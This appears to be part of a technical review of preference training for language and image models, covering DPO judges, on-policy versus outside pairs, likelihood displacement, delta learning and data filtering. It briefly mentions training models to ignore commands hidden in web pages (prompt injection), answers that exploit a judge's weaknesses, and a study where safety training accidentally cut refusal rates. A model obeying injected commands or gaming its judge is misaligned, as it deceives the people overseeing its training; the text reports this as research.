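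The advantage should remain after swapping the order of the answers, matching their lengths, and paraphrasing them. It should also hold on questions the generator usually gets wrong, where Roytburg and colleagues' results suggest a judge with the same weaknesses would fail first. The trusted labels must come from people or from answers a computer can check, because a third model may share the judge's biases.

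A good result on this test doesn't show that the judge's verdicts will improve training. To check that, a developer could train three copies of one model on the same pairs, one with the judge's verdicts, one with the generator's own ranking and one with random labels. Wang and colleagues' experiment with Llama-2 comes close to comparing the first two, and the external judge did clearly better, although it had access to correct answers. The random labels are needed because a developer could otherwise credit the judge with an improvement that came from some other part of the training. Pham and colleagues' method, for example, worked about as well with CLIP's nearly random labels as with Qwen's.

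An even simpler check for judges of answers about images is to change the image and leave the question and answers the same. For example, if a photograph shows a red bus, and one answer calls the bus red while the other calls it blue, a judge that uses the image should reverse its verdict when the bus is recoloured blue. A text-only reward model, such as the one in Synth-Align, would return the same verdict for both images.

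## Must the pairs come from the model being trained?

Even a well-informed judge can only rank the outputs it receives, so the model that wrote them also matters. A developer can sample both answers from the model in training or reuse pairs that other models wrote. Sampling takes more work because each new version of the model needs new answers and new verdicts. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the developer generates one batch from a recent version of the model before training and mixes it with existing pairs.

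*P²-DPO* defines on-policy pairs to include any answer that the reference model has a non-trivial chance of producing, even if another model wrote it.

### What DPO does with unfamiliar answers

The update that DPO makes on a single pair shows why the distinction matters. If $m$ is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss, training moves the parameters in the direction

$$\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

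The bracket is the change that would raise the chosen answer's probability minus the change that would raise the rejected answer's. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model separates the two answers.

This expression doesn't include the answers the model usually gives. Suppose a chatbot nearly always gives one of three replies, and a pair contains two other replies that it would each write once in a billion attempts. If training makes the chosen reply a thousand times more likely, users will still almost never see it. They will see the three usual replies, whose probabilities change only because they depend on the same parameters. That change may be an improvement, but no judge has compared those three replies.

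*P²-DPO* argues that the update also vanishes when the reference model would almost never write the chosen answer. This can happen later in training, but not at the start, when the two models are identical and the weight is 0.5 for every pair. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and the chosen answer's log-probability rises from −100 to −50 while the rejected answer's stays the same. Then $m$ is 5 and the weight falls to 0.007, although the model is still extremely unlikely to write the chosen answer.

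### When the chosen answer loses probability too

Likelihood displacement, in which the chosen answer becomes less likely even as the loss falls, can also occur with familiar answers. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it benign if the outputs that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They looked for it in a very simple setting, with one-word answers and a single training prompt that asked the model whether it agreed with a statement.

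| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word, at the start and at its lowest | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85, 0.01 | Yes, and a variant of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65, 0.44 | Yeah, and variants of Yes and No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99, 0.03 | variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98, 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |

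This happens because a language model scores words using a vector for each one, and training on a pair favours other words whose vectors point in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's. In a simplified example, the vectors have two coordinates, one for negation and one for emphasis. If the chosen word, No, is (3, 1) and the rejected word, Never, is (3, 2), the negation they share cancels out and the difference is (0, −1). Nope, a synonym of No at (3, 1), has an inner product of −1 with this difference, while Yes, at (−3, 0), has 0. The update therefore favours Yes over Nope, although the developer wanted a negative answer.

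For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the CHES score (centered hidden embedding similarity). Let $S_w$ and $S_l$ be the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and rejected answers. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\langle S_w,S_l\rangle-\|S_w\|^2$$

and a higher score means that the model represents the two answers more similarly. The researchers ranked UltraFeedback pairs by this score and trained models on groups of 512. The higher a group's scores, the more probability its chosen answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen answers gained. Counting the edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

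Displacement did harm in an experiment meant to make chat models refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge preferred refusals to compliance. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so a reward model picked the better one. DPO lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

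These pairs were on-policy, so sampling from the trained model gave no protection. Pairs written by various other models and labelled by people did not cause the problem. Training on only the 5% of on-policy pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the drop. This is better evidence that similarity was to blame, because filtering leaves the authorship unchanged. Razin and colleagues also note that DPO often improves general helpfulness, so displacement may be mostly benign in that setting.

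### The evidence for fresh samples

On-policy data has more support from tests of overall performance. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) compared training methods on small artificial problems and on language models. Methods that sampled from the current model, or that actively lowered the probability of poor answers, as DPO does, generally did better than methods that only imitated good answers from a fixed dataset.

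On-policy sampling helped most when the original model rarely wrote the best answers. Each update moves the model a little closer to writing them, and the next samples come from the updated model. When the model already wrote the best answers often, imitating a fixed dataset could work well. The reward model that scored the new samples had learned from the same fixed data, so the benefit did not come from extra human judgment.

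A later comparison shows that the benefit depends on the model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models for two rounds, using either UltraFeedback answers or the model's own. PairRM, a small reward model, labelled both kinds of pairs. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, adjusted for answer length.

| Pairs used | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
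|---|---|---|---|
| none | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| UltraFeedback, one round | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| own answers, one round | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| UltraFeedback, two rounds | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| UltraFeedback, then own answers | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |

Llama-3 always gained more from its own answers than from other models' answers, and two rounds of training on its own brought it to 44.5%. Phi-2, with only 2.7 billion parameters, got worse when its first round used its own answers. Zephyr needed a first round on other models' answers, but then gained four times as much from its own answers as from a second round of UltraFeedback.

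Sun and colleagues explain this by proposing that a model goes through two stages. It first needs varied answers that show it what the judge prefers, and later needs high-quality answers close to what it already writes. This explanation is partly circular, because they assign a model to a stage based on which data helped it more. They also propose estimating the stage by checking whether the outside answers or the model's own are closer to the text that the judge's preferences imply. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that a weak model's samples seldom include a good answer for the judge to choose.

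### Weak answers can still teach

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) argues that pairs written by other models can teach a model through the difference between their answers, even if the model could write better ones itself. To test this, the researchers removed from UltraFeedback all answers by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B or stronger. Training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate the remaining chosen answers lowered its average benchmark score from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it with DPO on the same answers, paired with worse ones, raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

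Geng and colleagues ran their largest experiment on Tülu 3, an open language model whose developers had built its preference data from strong models' answers and GPT-4o's scores. The scoring alone cost about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but had one small model write every chosen answer and an even smaller one write every rejected answer, with no judge checking the pairs. They then used these pairs to train the version of Tülu 3 that had been fine-tuned but had not yet had preference training, and averaged its results on 11 benchmarks.

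| Preference pairs | Score of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Tülu's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| original Tülu 3 data | several strong models | 63.0 |

The rule of preferring the larger model's response agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the pairs in the best set. Relabelling that set with GPT-4o's verdicts gave a score of 62.9, so the more expensive judge did not improve the overall result.

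The "weak" Qwen 2.5 3B scores 63.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, while Tülu began at 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 may be partly due to training on better mathematics. That explanation is less likely for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Llama 3.2 3B scores 75.7 there, just below Tülu's initial 76.0, yet its answers helped raise Tülu to 81.5. The main comparison is between weak and strong sources of data, so it doesn't establish whether Tülu would have learned more from its own samples.

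Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple classifier. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ measure how closely the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher match the true rule, with 1 for a perfect match. With enough dimensions and a suitable amount of training, the student improves if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)>\alpha_0\,e$$

where $e$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points towards the student's existing errors. Suppose the student is right about 80% of the time ($\alpha_0=0.8$) and the teachers 60% and 53% ($\alpha_c=0.3$, $\alpha_r=0.1$). The left side is 0.072, so the student can learn from them if $e$ is below 0.09. For a student that is right 90% of the time ($\alpha_0=0.95$), the limit drops to about 0.02. Random errors hardly overlap in a space with many dimensions, so most pairs of teachers qualify. Language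 models trained on similar web text may share errors, which makes the result less secure for them.

The difference between two answers also gives the model a direction in which to change, but no point at which to stop. In another test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to prefer answers with three bold section headings to answers with two. The model averaged 5.9 headings before training, and training it to imitate the three-heading answers reduced this to 4.4. Preference training with DPO raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word becoming a heading. Pairs with equal numbers of headings had almost no effect. An unintended but consistent difference, such as one in length, could presumably cause drift in the same way.

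A larger quality gap generally helped, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. But Tülu got worse when trained on either of two sets of pairs in which a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers were chosen over those of the 32- or 14-billion version. Both the chosen and the rejected answers became less probable during this training. Geng and colleagues suspect that likelihood displacement is particularly harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because it then makes good behaviour less likely.

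### When good and bad samples grow alike

As the model improves, on-policy training can run out of useful differences between chosen and rejected answers. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a self-rewarding loop on Llama-3.1-8B and had GPT-4o-mini score the pairs. Over four rounds, the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrank to about a ninth of its original size, and the model's internal representations of the two became more alike. The paper proves that the term contrasting the two answers in DPO's update shrinks as their representations converge, so the model eventually learns almost nothing from the pairs. The refusal experiment suggests a worse possibility, that many small updates along an irrelevant difference can add up.

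The remedy, Temporal Self-Rewarding, takes the two answers from different versions of the model:

1. The current model and the original fine-tuned model each write seven answers to a prompt, and the current model scores them all.
2. The current model's best answer becomes the chosen one. The lowest-scoring answer from either model becomes the rejected one.
3. DPO on these pairs produces a temporary "future" model, which writes seven more answers. If the best of them outscores the chosen answer, it takes its place.
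4. The current model then trains on the updated pairs.

The researchers gave this method two rounds and ordinary self-rewarding four, so that both used the same amount of computing. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 29.4% with this method (27.9% after adjusting for length) and 19.7% with ordinary self-rewarding (19.9% adjusted). Without the future model, four rounds reached 29.1% (25.7% adjusted), so the old rejected answers account for nearly all of the unadjusted improvement. The gain was much smaller for Llama-3.1-70B, whose unadjusted rate rose from 32.9% to 33.7%. A stronger external judge improved both methods, so keeping the chosen and rejected answers apart doesn't replace a good judge.

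*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes its rejected answers from real users' conversations with ChatGPT. The name stands for Dissatisfaction-Refined Iterative Preference Training and does not refer to distribution drift. It uses conversations in which a GPT-4-based method detected dissatisfaction. These made up 12% of the collection, compared with 5% that showed signs of satisfaction. The rejected answer is always the reply that disappointed the user. In each round, the current model writes a new chosen answer after reading the user's complaint and an instruction to improve.

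The DRIFT experiments compared the method with SPIN and iterative DPO on Qwen2.5-7B. SPIN uses fixed good replies as the chosen answers and the model's own samples as the rejected ones. Iterative DPO uses the model's own samples for both, and the model sees the user's complaint only when writing the chosen answer. All three methods began with a warm-up on 491 pairs in which a revised reply had satisfied the user, then trained for two rounds on about 4,000 examples. WildBench is a set of difficult real user requests.

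| Training | WildBench score | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | The same, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| warm-up only | 49.1 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| SPIN | 37.9 | 20.6% | 29.0% |
| iterative DPO | 48.9 | 41.2% | 40.1% |
| DRIFT | 51.1 | 43.8% | 41.5% |

DRIFT beat both SPIN and iterative DPO, but on the length-adjusted measure it did slightly worse than the warm-up alone. With all 11,000 dissatisfied replies, it reached 42.7%, barely above the warm-up. The WildBench gain is more convincing. In a longer run, the score peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and was still 51.2 in the fifth. DRIFT's answers also covered more of the high-scoring range than the other two methods' answers did, but that comparison doesn't show whether variety fell relative to the original model.

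No judge checks whether the new answer is better than the old reply. If the model repeats the mistake, DPO rewards it. The paper's guarantee of a lasting training signal doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that a fixed share of the pairs remains informative. Delta learning suggests that the method worked anyway because Qwen's new answers were probably better on average than replies that had annoyed people. It may also explain SPIN's failure. If the fixed replies were worse than Qwen's own, SPIN trained Qwen to prefer the worse replies. The DRIFT paper itself attributes SPIN's decline to the fixed replies becoming stale.

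### Image generators without a reference model

With images, developers often want the model to learn something it rarely produces, such as a cartoon style or one particular dog. Keeping the model close to the reference model then hinders training. Hong, Paul and colleagues (2026) call the gap between the preference data and the reference model's outputs "reference mismatch" in *Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models Without Reference*. Lowering $\beta$ loosens the constraint, but they argue that it often damages image quality.

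Their method, MaPO, removes the reference model. Let $\ell_w$ and $\ell_l$ be the trained model's squared errors in predicting the noise in the chosen and rejected images. MaPO minimises

$$\ell_w-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(\phi(\ell_w)-\phi(\ell_l)\big),\qquad \phi(\ell)=\left(\frac{\ell}{e^{\ell}-1}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ now sets the shape of the score $\phi$ instead of a penalty for leaving the reference. The score is close to 1 when the error is small and falls towards 0 as it grows. The first term trains the model directly on the chosen image, so a loss of quality on both images no longer goes unpunished. The second term rewards a gap between the images, but because each score lies between 0 and 1, the gap can't grow without limit as it can in Diffusion-DPO.

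Hong and colleagues tested MaPO on SDXL. In ordinary preference training on Pick-a-Pic v2, where the mismatch was smallest, MaPO matched Diffusion-DPO on PickScore (22.9 for both), scored slightly higher on HPSv2.1 (31.2 against 31.1), and had a higher aesthetic score (6.34 against 6.03). They then built pairs for cultural representation, safety and cartoon style, using images from a stronger generator, FLUX.1-Schnell. MaPO's lead over Diffusion-DPO grew with the mismatch, which was smallest for cultural representation and largest for cartoon style. After training on 5,000 cartoon pairs, the MaPO model drew a landscape in the intended style, while the Diffusion-DPO model did not.

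Three tasks are a small sample for establishing a trend, and the vision-language models that scored the results had also selected the training pairs. The task with the largest mismatch, learning a specific object from a few photographs, gives weaker support. On that task, MaPO was compared with DCO, a specialised method that keeps a reference model. The two were nearly equal in likeness to the target (89.5 for MaPO, 89.1 for DCO), though MaPO followed prompts better (73.6 against 70.5). MaPO also cut training time by 14.5% compared with Diffusion-DPO. But nothing in its loss ties the model to its earlier outputs, and these scores don't measure how much of the model's original range remains.

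### Which pairs suit which model

On-policy pairs are better when the model sometimes writes good answers and the judge can recognise them. A developer can test this by sampling several answers to each prompt. If all of them are poor, as they may have been for Phi-2, the judge has no good answer to choose. If they are nearly identical, as with two refusals, the model may learn an accidental difference between them. In both cases an answer from another source can help, and the pair may need only one.

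Pairs from other models work when the chosen answers are not much worse than the trained model's own and the gap between the chosen and rejected answers reflects the quality the developer wants. They are riskier when both answers are far better than anything the model writes, because lowering the probability of the rejected one can suppress good behaviour. For a model at Zephyr's stage, outside pairs followed by fresh samples worked better than outside pairs alone. The experiments used different models, prompts and judges, so they don't establish a general point for switching from outside pairs to fresh samples.

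Dropping the reference model makes sense when the developer wants the outputs to change a lot, as with a new artistic style. When the aim is to improve a model without changing the rest of its behaviour, the reference model is useful because it limits how far the model changes, though this also slows learning from unfamiliar pairs.

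## Can bad pairs be found one at a time?

Some pairs will reinforce the wrong behavior, whichever model writes the outputs. Most quality control methods keep or discard pairs one at a time. But pairs can be bad in several ways, and a test for one fault may miss the others.

| Fault | Example | Tests that can find it | What the tests miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdict | the judge prefers the answer with the wrong date | a second judge, a reference answer | errors that both judges make |
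| Two poor outputs | both descriptions invent a dog | a minimum score for the chosen output | poor outputs that the judge overrates |
| No real difference | two refusals in slightly different words | a minimum score margin | ties that the judge scores as clear wins |
| Difference in the wrong feature | the better answer is also three times as long | length limits, outputs that match in everything else | features that nobody thought to check |
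| Broken image or text | an answer repeats one word until it reaches the length limit | format rules, repetition counts | well-formed nonsense |

### Rules that need no judge

The simplest tests count words or check a format. *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks* (Huang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) applied such rules to data that a single model wrote and graded. Qwen-2.5-7B read a document, wrote a question about it, answered the question 32 times, wrote a scoring guide and graded the answers. The researchers discarded malformed answers and grades, then paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one. They dropped a pair if the scores were equal or the lengths differed by more than 100 words.

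These rules kept between 22% and 65% of the questions, depending on the task and the version of the model. For those questions, the base version, which had no instruction training, still averaged only 9 to 11 valid answers out of 32, while the instruction-tuned version averaged 24 to 29.

A 100-word limit on the difference in length is strict for long answers and lenient for short ones. It allows a 20-word answer to be paired with a 120-word one, which the Japanese LLM-jp-4 pipeline's limit of 1.5 times would forbid. For a 1,000-word answer, the ratio is the looser rule. Neither rule removes a length difference that is consistent across pairs. If the chosen answer is 60 words longer in every pair, all the pairs can pass the 100-word rule, and DPO may exaggerate the difference, as it did with headings in the delta learning experiments.

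Near-duplicates give one lesson too much weight. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, built pairs that teach a model which instruction to obey when two conflict, such as a platform's safety policy and a command hidden in a web page. They assembled prompts from libraries of text for each level of authority, and removed entries whose sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) were too similar to those of other entries. Applying this test to the two answers within a pair would be a mistake, because answers as similar as "the bus is red" and "the bus is blue" may differ in exactly what the pair should teach.

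Detecting broken text requires a separate test. In *DharmaOCR*, Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained models to transcribe scanned documents, mostly in Brazilian Portuguese. Such models sometimes get stuck repeating a word or passage. During evaluation, the researchers counted an output as looping if it reached the length limit and contained repeated passages.

A filter that removes text with high perplexity would not catch these loops, because each repetition makes the next one more predictable. Suppose ten ordinary tokens each have a probability of 0.5 and the next 990 tokens, all repeats, each have a probability of 0.99. The perplexity of the whole text is about 1.02, close to the minimum of 1.

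Cardoso and colleagues kept looping outputs as rejected answers so that DPO would train against them. On 496 test documents, this training reduced loops from 8 to 1 for one model and from 80 to 20 for another. Transcription quality changed little for four of the five models but fell from 0.819 to 0.793 for the fifth. Broken text can be useful in a rejected answer if the model being trained makes that mistake, although it is a fault in a chosen answer.

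### What agreement between judges can remove

The usual way to catch a wrong verdict is to ask a second judge and drop the pair if the two disagree. If each judge is right on 80% of pairs and their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs and both are wrong on 4%. They therefore agree on 68% of pairs, and 94% of those shared verdicts are correct.

Out of 10,000 pairs, the rule removes 1,600 wrong verdicts and 1,600 right ones. Losing the right ones does little harm, because when two equally accurate judges disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the developer learns nothing from either verdict.

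Real judges rarely make independent errors. Even judges that share no biases tend to get the same pairs wrong, because some pairs are harder than others. Suppose each judge is always right on an easy half of the pairs and right only 60% of the time on a hard half. Each judge's overall accuracy is still 80%, but keeping only the pairs they agree on removes fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent.

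| Errors of two judges, each 80% accurate | Pairs kept | Correct verdicts among them |
|---|---|---|
| independent | 68% | 94% |
| independent, but only on the hard half | 76% | 89% |
| identical | 100% | 80% |

In the second row, the filter discards pairs only from the hard half, whose share of the dataset falls from 50% to 34%. This makes the labels more accurate overall but leaves an easier dataset. In the last row, the filter removes nothing.

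Bolliger and Jäger used judges from different companies, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to score pairs that had passed automated filters. Two such judges are less likely to share errors than one model given two prompts, although models trained on similar text can still make the same mistakes.

Requiring two judges to agree also wastes data when one is much better than the other. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, with independent errors, they agree on only 58% of pairs. Accuracy among those pairs is 93%, just three points higher than the stronger judge's alone, and the stronger judge is right on 86% of the discarded pairs. Cardoso and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting scores from two judges, reviewing the results themselves, and keeping only the scores from the judge they found more faithful and consistent.

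### A top score with a negative critique

Some wrong verdicts come from data processing. In 2023, Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, found an error of this kind in UltraFeedback, the public dataset that GPT-4 scored. After sorting the answers by score, Argilla found that some had the highest possible overall score, 10, even though GPT-4's written critiques of them were strongly negative.

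Argilla found and reported hundreds of such cases. It also built new pairs from the average of GPT-4's separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. UltraFeedback's developers later corrected the overall scores.

A filter that favours wide score margins would have kept these errors. If an answer that deserved a 1 is recorded as a 10, it beats an answer with a 6 by four points when it should have lost by five. A second judge might have caught the error, but comparing each score with the critique beside it could also have caught it with much less work.

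### How wide a margin should be

Minimum margins work well against random errors but don't protect against a judge's biases. Suppose a judge's score for each answer has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. If one answer is truly half a point better, the judge puts the pair in the wrong order 36% of the time. If it is two points better, this happens 8% of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether the margin, the score gap between a pair's two answers, can be too wide. Huang and colleagues always pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and report that this gives mostly correct training signals even though their model's grades are imperfect. But Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, discard pairs more than five points apart on a ten-point scale. They cite *AIR* (He and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that pairs at least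 four points apart lowered reward accuracy by 5.42 points, and *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao and colleagues, 2025) for the finding that DPO works best with moderate margins.

A very wide margin between the judge's scores is suspect because it may come from a recording error or from an answer that exploits a weakness in the judge. The margin may also be correct but the pair obvious, as when one answer is in the wrong language. Standard DPO ignores the size of the judge's margin, so at the start of training it gives an obvious pair the same weight in the loss as a subtle one.

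Part of the dispute may stem from how many answers developers sample. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of four answers is on average about one standard deviation below the mean, and the worst of 32 is about two below. Xiao and colleagues recommend using an answer about two standard deviations below the mean as the rejected one, rather than the worst answer. The two rules pick similar answers from 32 samples but different ones from hundreds, where the worst answer is likely to be an outlier.

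### Using the trained model's own probabilities

The model that will learn from a pair can also help test it. In *P²-DPO*, a vision-language model writes both answers, and the one written with the better view of the image is labeled as chosen. For one type of pair, the model writes the chosen answer with an extra close-up of the region it was attending to, and the rejected answer after that region has been partly erased. For the other type, it writes the chosen answer from a clean image and the rejected one from a noisy copy. No judge compares the answers, so the label is wrong whenever the worse view produces the better answer.

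The researchers filtered the pairs with two rules. Both answers had to have a perplexity below 2.50 under the reference model, and the log-probability margin had to stay within fixed limits:

$$-0.174\;\le\;\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)-\log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\;\le\;0.208$$

The published averages fit this formula only if the logarithms are averages per token. In that case, a typical token in the chosen answer is about 23% more probable than one in the rejected answer at the upper limit. A pair above that limit teaches the model a preference it already has. A pair below the lower limit strongly contradicts the model's preference, and its label is either wrong or especially instructive.

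The limits are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the margins, so this rule removes 5% of any dataset, regardless of its quality. The two rules together removed 287 of 5,733 pairs, also 5%, so the perplexity rule apparently removed almost no additional pairs. These cut-offs would not suit pairs from other models, whose margins can be far larger.

To check the filter, the researchers used Qwen3-Max, a large language model, to compare both answers in each pair with a good and a bad human answer to the same question. The model marked a pair as invalid if the chosen answer was closer to the bad human answer or scored lower than the rejected one. It marked 510 pairs as invalid, including 236 of the 287 that the filter had removed. Removing 287 pairs at random would have caught about 26 of the invalid pairs.

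This is good evidence that the filter finds bad pairs, although it missed more than half of those that Qwen3-Max flagged. Filtering reduced the flagged share of the dataset from 8.9% to 5.0%. The paper doesn't report whether the invalid pairs were mostly above the upper limit or below the lower one, which would help explain why the filter works. Its ablation tests leave the filter in place, so the filter's effect on the trained model is unknown.

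### Difficult pairs and wrong pairs look alike

A related test measures how hard a pair is to learn. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), Chengqian Gao and colleagues propose Selective DPO, which removes the most difficult pairs. They measure a pair's difficulty by its DPO loss under helper models trained on other pairs. Across four language models and two datasets, the most difficult pairs made results worse. Removing them raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16% compared with ordinary DPO. Larger models could use harder pairs, which supports the researchers' view that a pair can be correct but beyond a model's capacity.

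The DPO loss on a pair is above 0.693 whenever the helper model favours the rejected answer. The most difficult pairs are therefore those where a model trained on the rest of the data disagrees most with the label. If most labels are right, this group will include many wrong labels, but also correct labels for unusual cases, such as a medical question where the reassuring answer is dangerous.

The method could also strengthen a bias in the data. If a judge usually favours long answers, the helper models will learn this preference, and pairs in which a short answer rightly wins will look difficult. Removing those pairs leaves a dataset in which length predicts the verdict even more strongly. A developer can check for this by having people label a sample of the removed pairs.

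Cardoso and colleagues combined ideas from Selective DPO with rules about score margins and reviews of random samples. Five transcriptions of each of 23,726 documents gave 237,260 possible pairs, and the team kept 49,170 of them (21%).

### Images that differ only where they should

The two images in a preference pair often differ in many irrelevant ways. Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026), in *Di3PO*, tried to remove those differences while teaching image generators to spell. They asked a stronger generator, Imagen 3, for a single picture of two panels with the same background, with a word spelled correctly on the left and misspelled on the right. They then cut the picture in half and used the left panel as the chosen image and the right panel as the rejected one.

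Diffusion-DPO normally adds the same noise to both images in a pair. Where the images are identical, the prediction errors are therefore nearly identical and mostly cancel in the loss, so the remaining loss comes mostly from the letters. The errors don't cancel exactly because the network's prediction for one part of an image depends on the rest.

Gemini 2.5, a vision-language model, checked whether the two images in each pair had matching backgrounds and contained slightly different text. A pair passed if Gemini approved it with a confidence above a threshold, such as 70 out of 100. The check caught pairs with no text, identical text, or different background colours.

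However, the instructions to Gemini did not include the word that should appear. If Imagen misspelled the word in both panels, or put the correct spelling on the wrong side, the pair could still pass. Software that reads text in images could catch these errors, and Reddy and colleagues already used such software to score their finished models. The instructions also required identical backgrounds, but included an example in which a pair with a slightly different background colour passed with a confidence of 80.

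The researchers trained SDXL on 300 pairs and tested it on 2,000 new prompts.

| Training of SDXL | Word error rate (lower is better) | Substring match (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.722 | 0.062 |
| imitation of the correct images | 0.721 | 0.061 |
| DPO, different backgrounds | 0.745 | 0.046 |
| DPO, matching backgrounds | 0.646 | 0.095 |

Training on pairs with matching backgrounds improved spelling, while pairs with different backgrounds made it slightly worse than no training. SDXL still got most words wrong. Stable Diffusion 3 improved by a similar amount, with its error rate falling from 0.676 to 0.576. The comparison between matching and different backgrounds supports building pairs that differ in only one respect. It doesn't show how much Gemini's check contributed, because Reddy and colleagues report no results for unchecked pairs.

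### Two scores for every answer

Text has no background to hold constant, so Wang and colleagues use scores to look for differences in the wrong feature. Their method, CAPS, starts from an explicit criterion, such as "cite primary sources". A language model writes questions the criterion might apply to, and several models answer each question, giving 20 answers in total. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scores every answer from 1 to 10 in two separate roles. The criterion judge scores how well the answer meets the criterion, and the blind judge scores overall quality without seeing the criterion. Each score is the median of three attempts.

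The next step, the activation test, asks whether the criterion matters for a particular question. Answers with a criterion score above 7 form one group and those below 7 form another. The test compares the blind judge's scores for the two groups using Cohen's $d$, the difference between their averages divided by their typical spread:

$$d=\frac{\bar s_{\text{meets}}-\bar s_{\text{fails}}}{s_p}$$

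If the blind scores are 7, 8 and 9 in one group and 6, 7 and 8 in the other, the averages differ by 1, the pooled standard deviation $s_p$ is 1, and $d$ is 1. CAPS keeps questions with $d$ between 0.5 and 2. A request for a poem would probably fall below this range for "cite primary sources", since citations don't make poems better. The upper limit removes trivial contrasts and accidents of small samples. For example, scores of 7, 7 and 7 against 6, 6 and 6 have no spread, so $d$ is infinite even though the averages differ by only 1.

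CAPS then examines each possible pair. If $\Delta_A$ is the gap between the answers' criterion scores and $\Delta_B$ the gap between their blind scores, the attribution ratio is

$$\mathrm{AR}=\frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A,\Delta_B)}$$

Both gaps must favour the chosen answer, and the ratio must be at least 0.6. The chosen answer also needs a blind score of at least 6, and $\Delta_B$ must be between 1 and 5. Among the pairs that pass, CAPS prioritises those with the highest value of $\mathrm{AR}\times\Delta_B$. This product is the smaller of the two gaps, so the method favours pairs whose answers get clearly different scores from both judges.

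One published pair concerns a patient who needs a drug to lower her triglycerides without harming her muscles. The chosen answer recommends omega-3 fatty acids, and the rejected one recommends fenofibrate, which can cause muscle damage. The blind judge scored them 8 and 6, while the criterion judge, given the requirements for a correct answer, scored them 9 and 1. The attribution ratio is therefore 1. The blind judge's 6 for a potentially harmful answer shows that a general quality score can miss a specific error.

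Despite its name, the ratio can't show what caused a preference. Suppose citing sources raises an answer's blind score by one point and extra length raises it by three, so the blind gap $\Delta_B$ is 4. If the criterion gap is 6, the ratio is still 1, although three-quarters of the blind gap comes from length. Wang and colleagues use the ratio only for ranking and filtering, not as a measured proportion.

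Both roles also use the same model, so they may share biases. When three other models replaced the blind judge on 50 pairs, they ranked the pairs similarly and reversed the preference in 2% to 8% of them.

### Comparison with human-labelled pairs

Wang and colleagues compared 20,000 CAPS pairs with 35,000 pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, by training Qwen3-8B on each with DPO. They had extracted the criteria for CAPS from HelpSteer3, so the CAPS pairs still drew indirectly on human judgments.

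| Test | Before | HelpSteer3 | CAPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, following exact instructions | 82.26 | 84.47 | 86.32 |
| IFBench, a harder test of the same skill | 25.67 | 32.33 | 35.00 |
| AlpacaEval | 57.00 | 66.51 | 68.59 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 59.00 | 58.96 | 74.53 |

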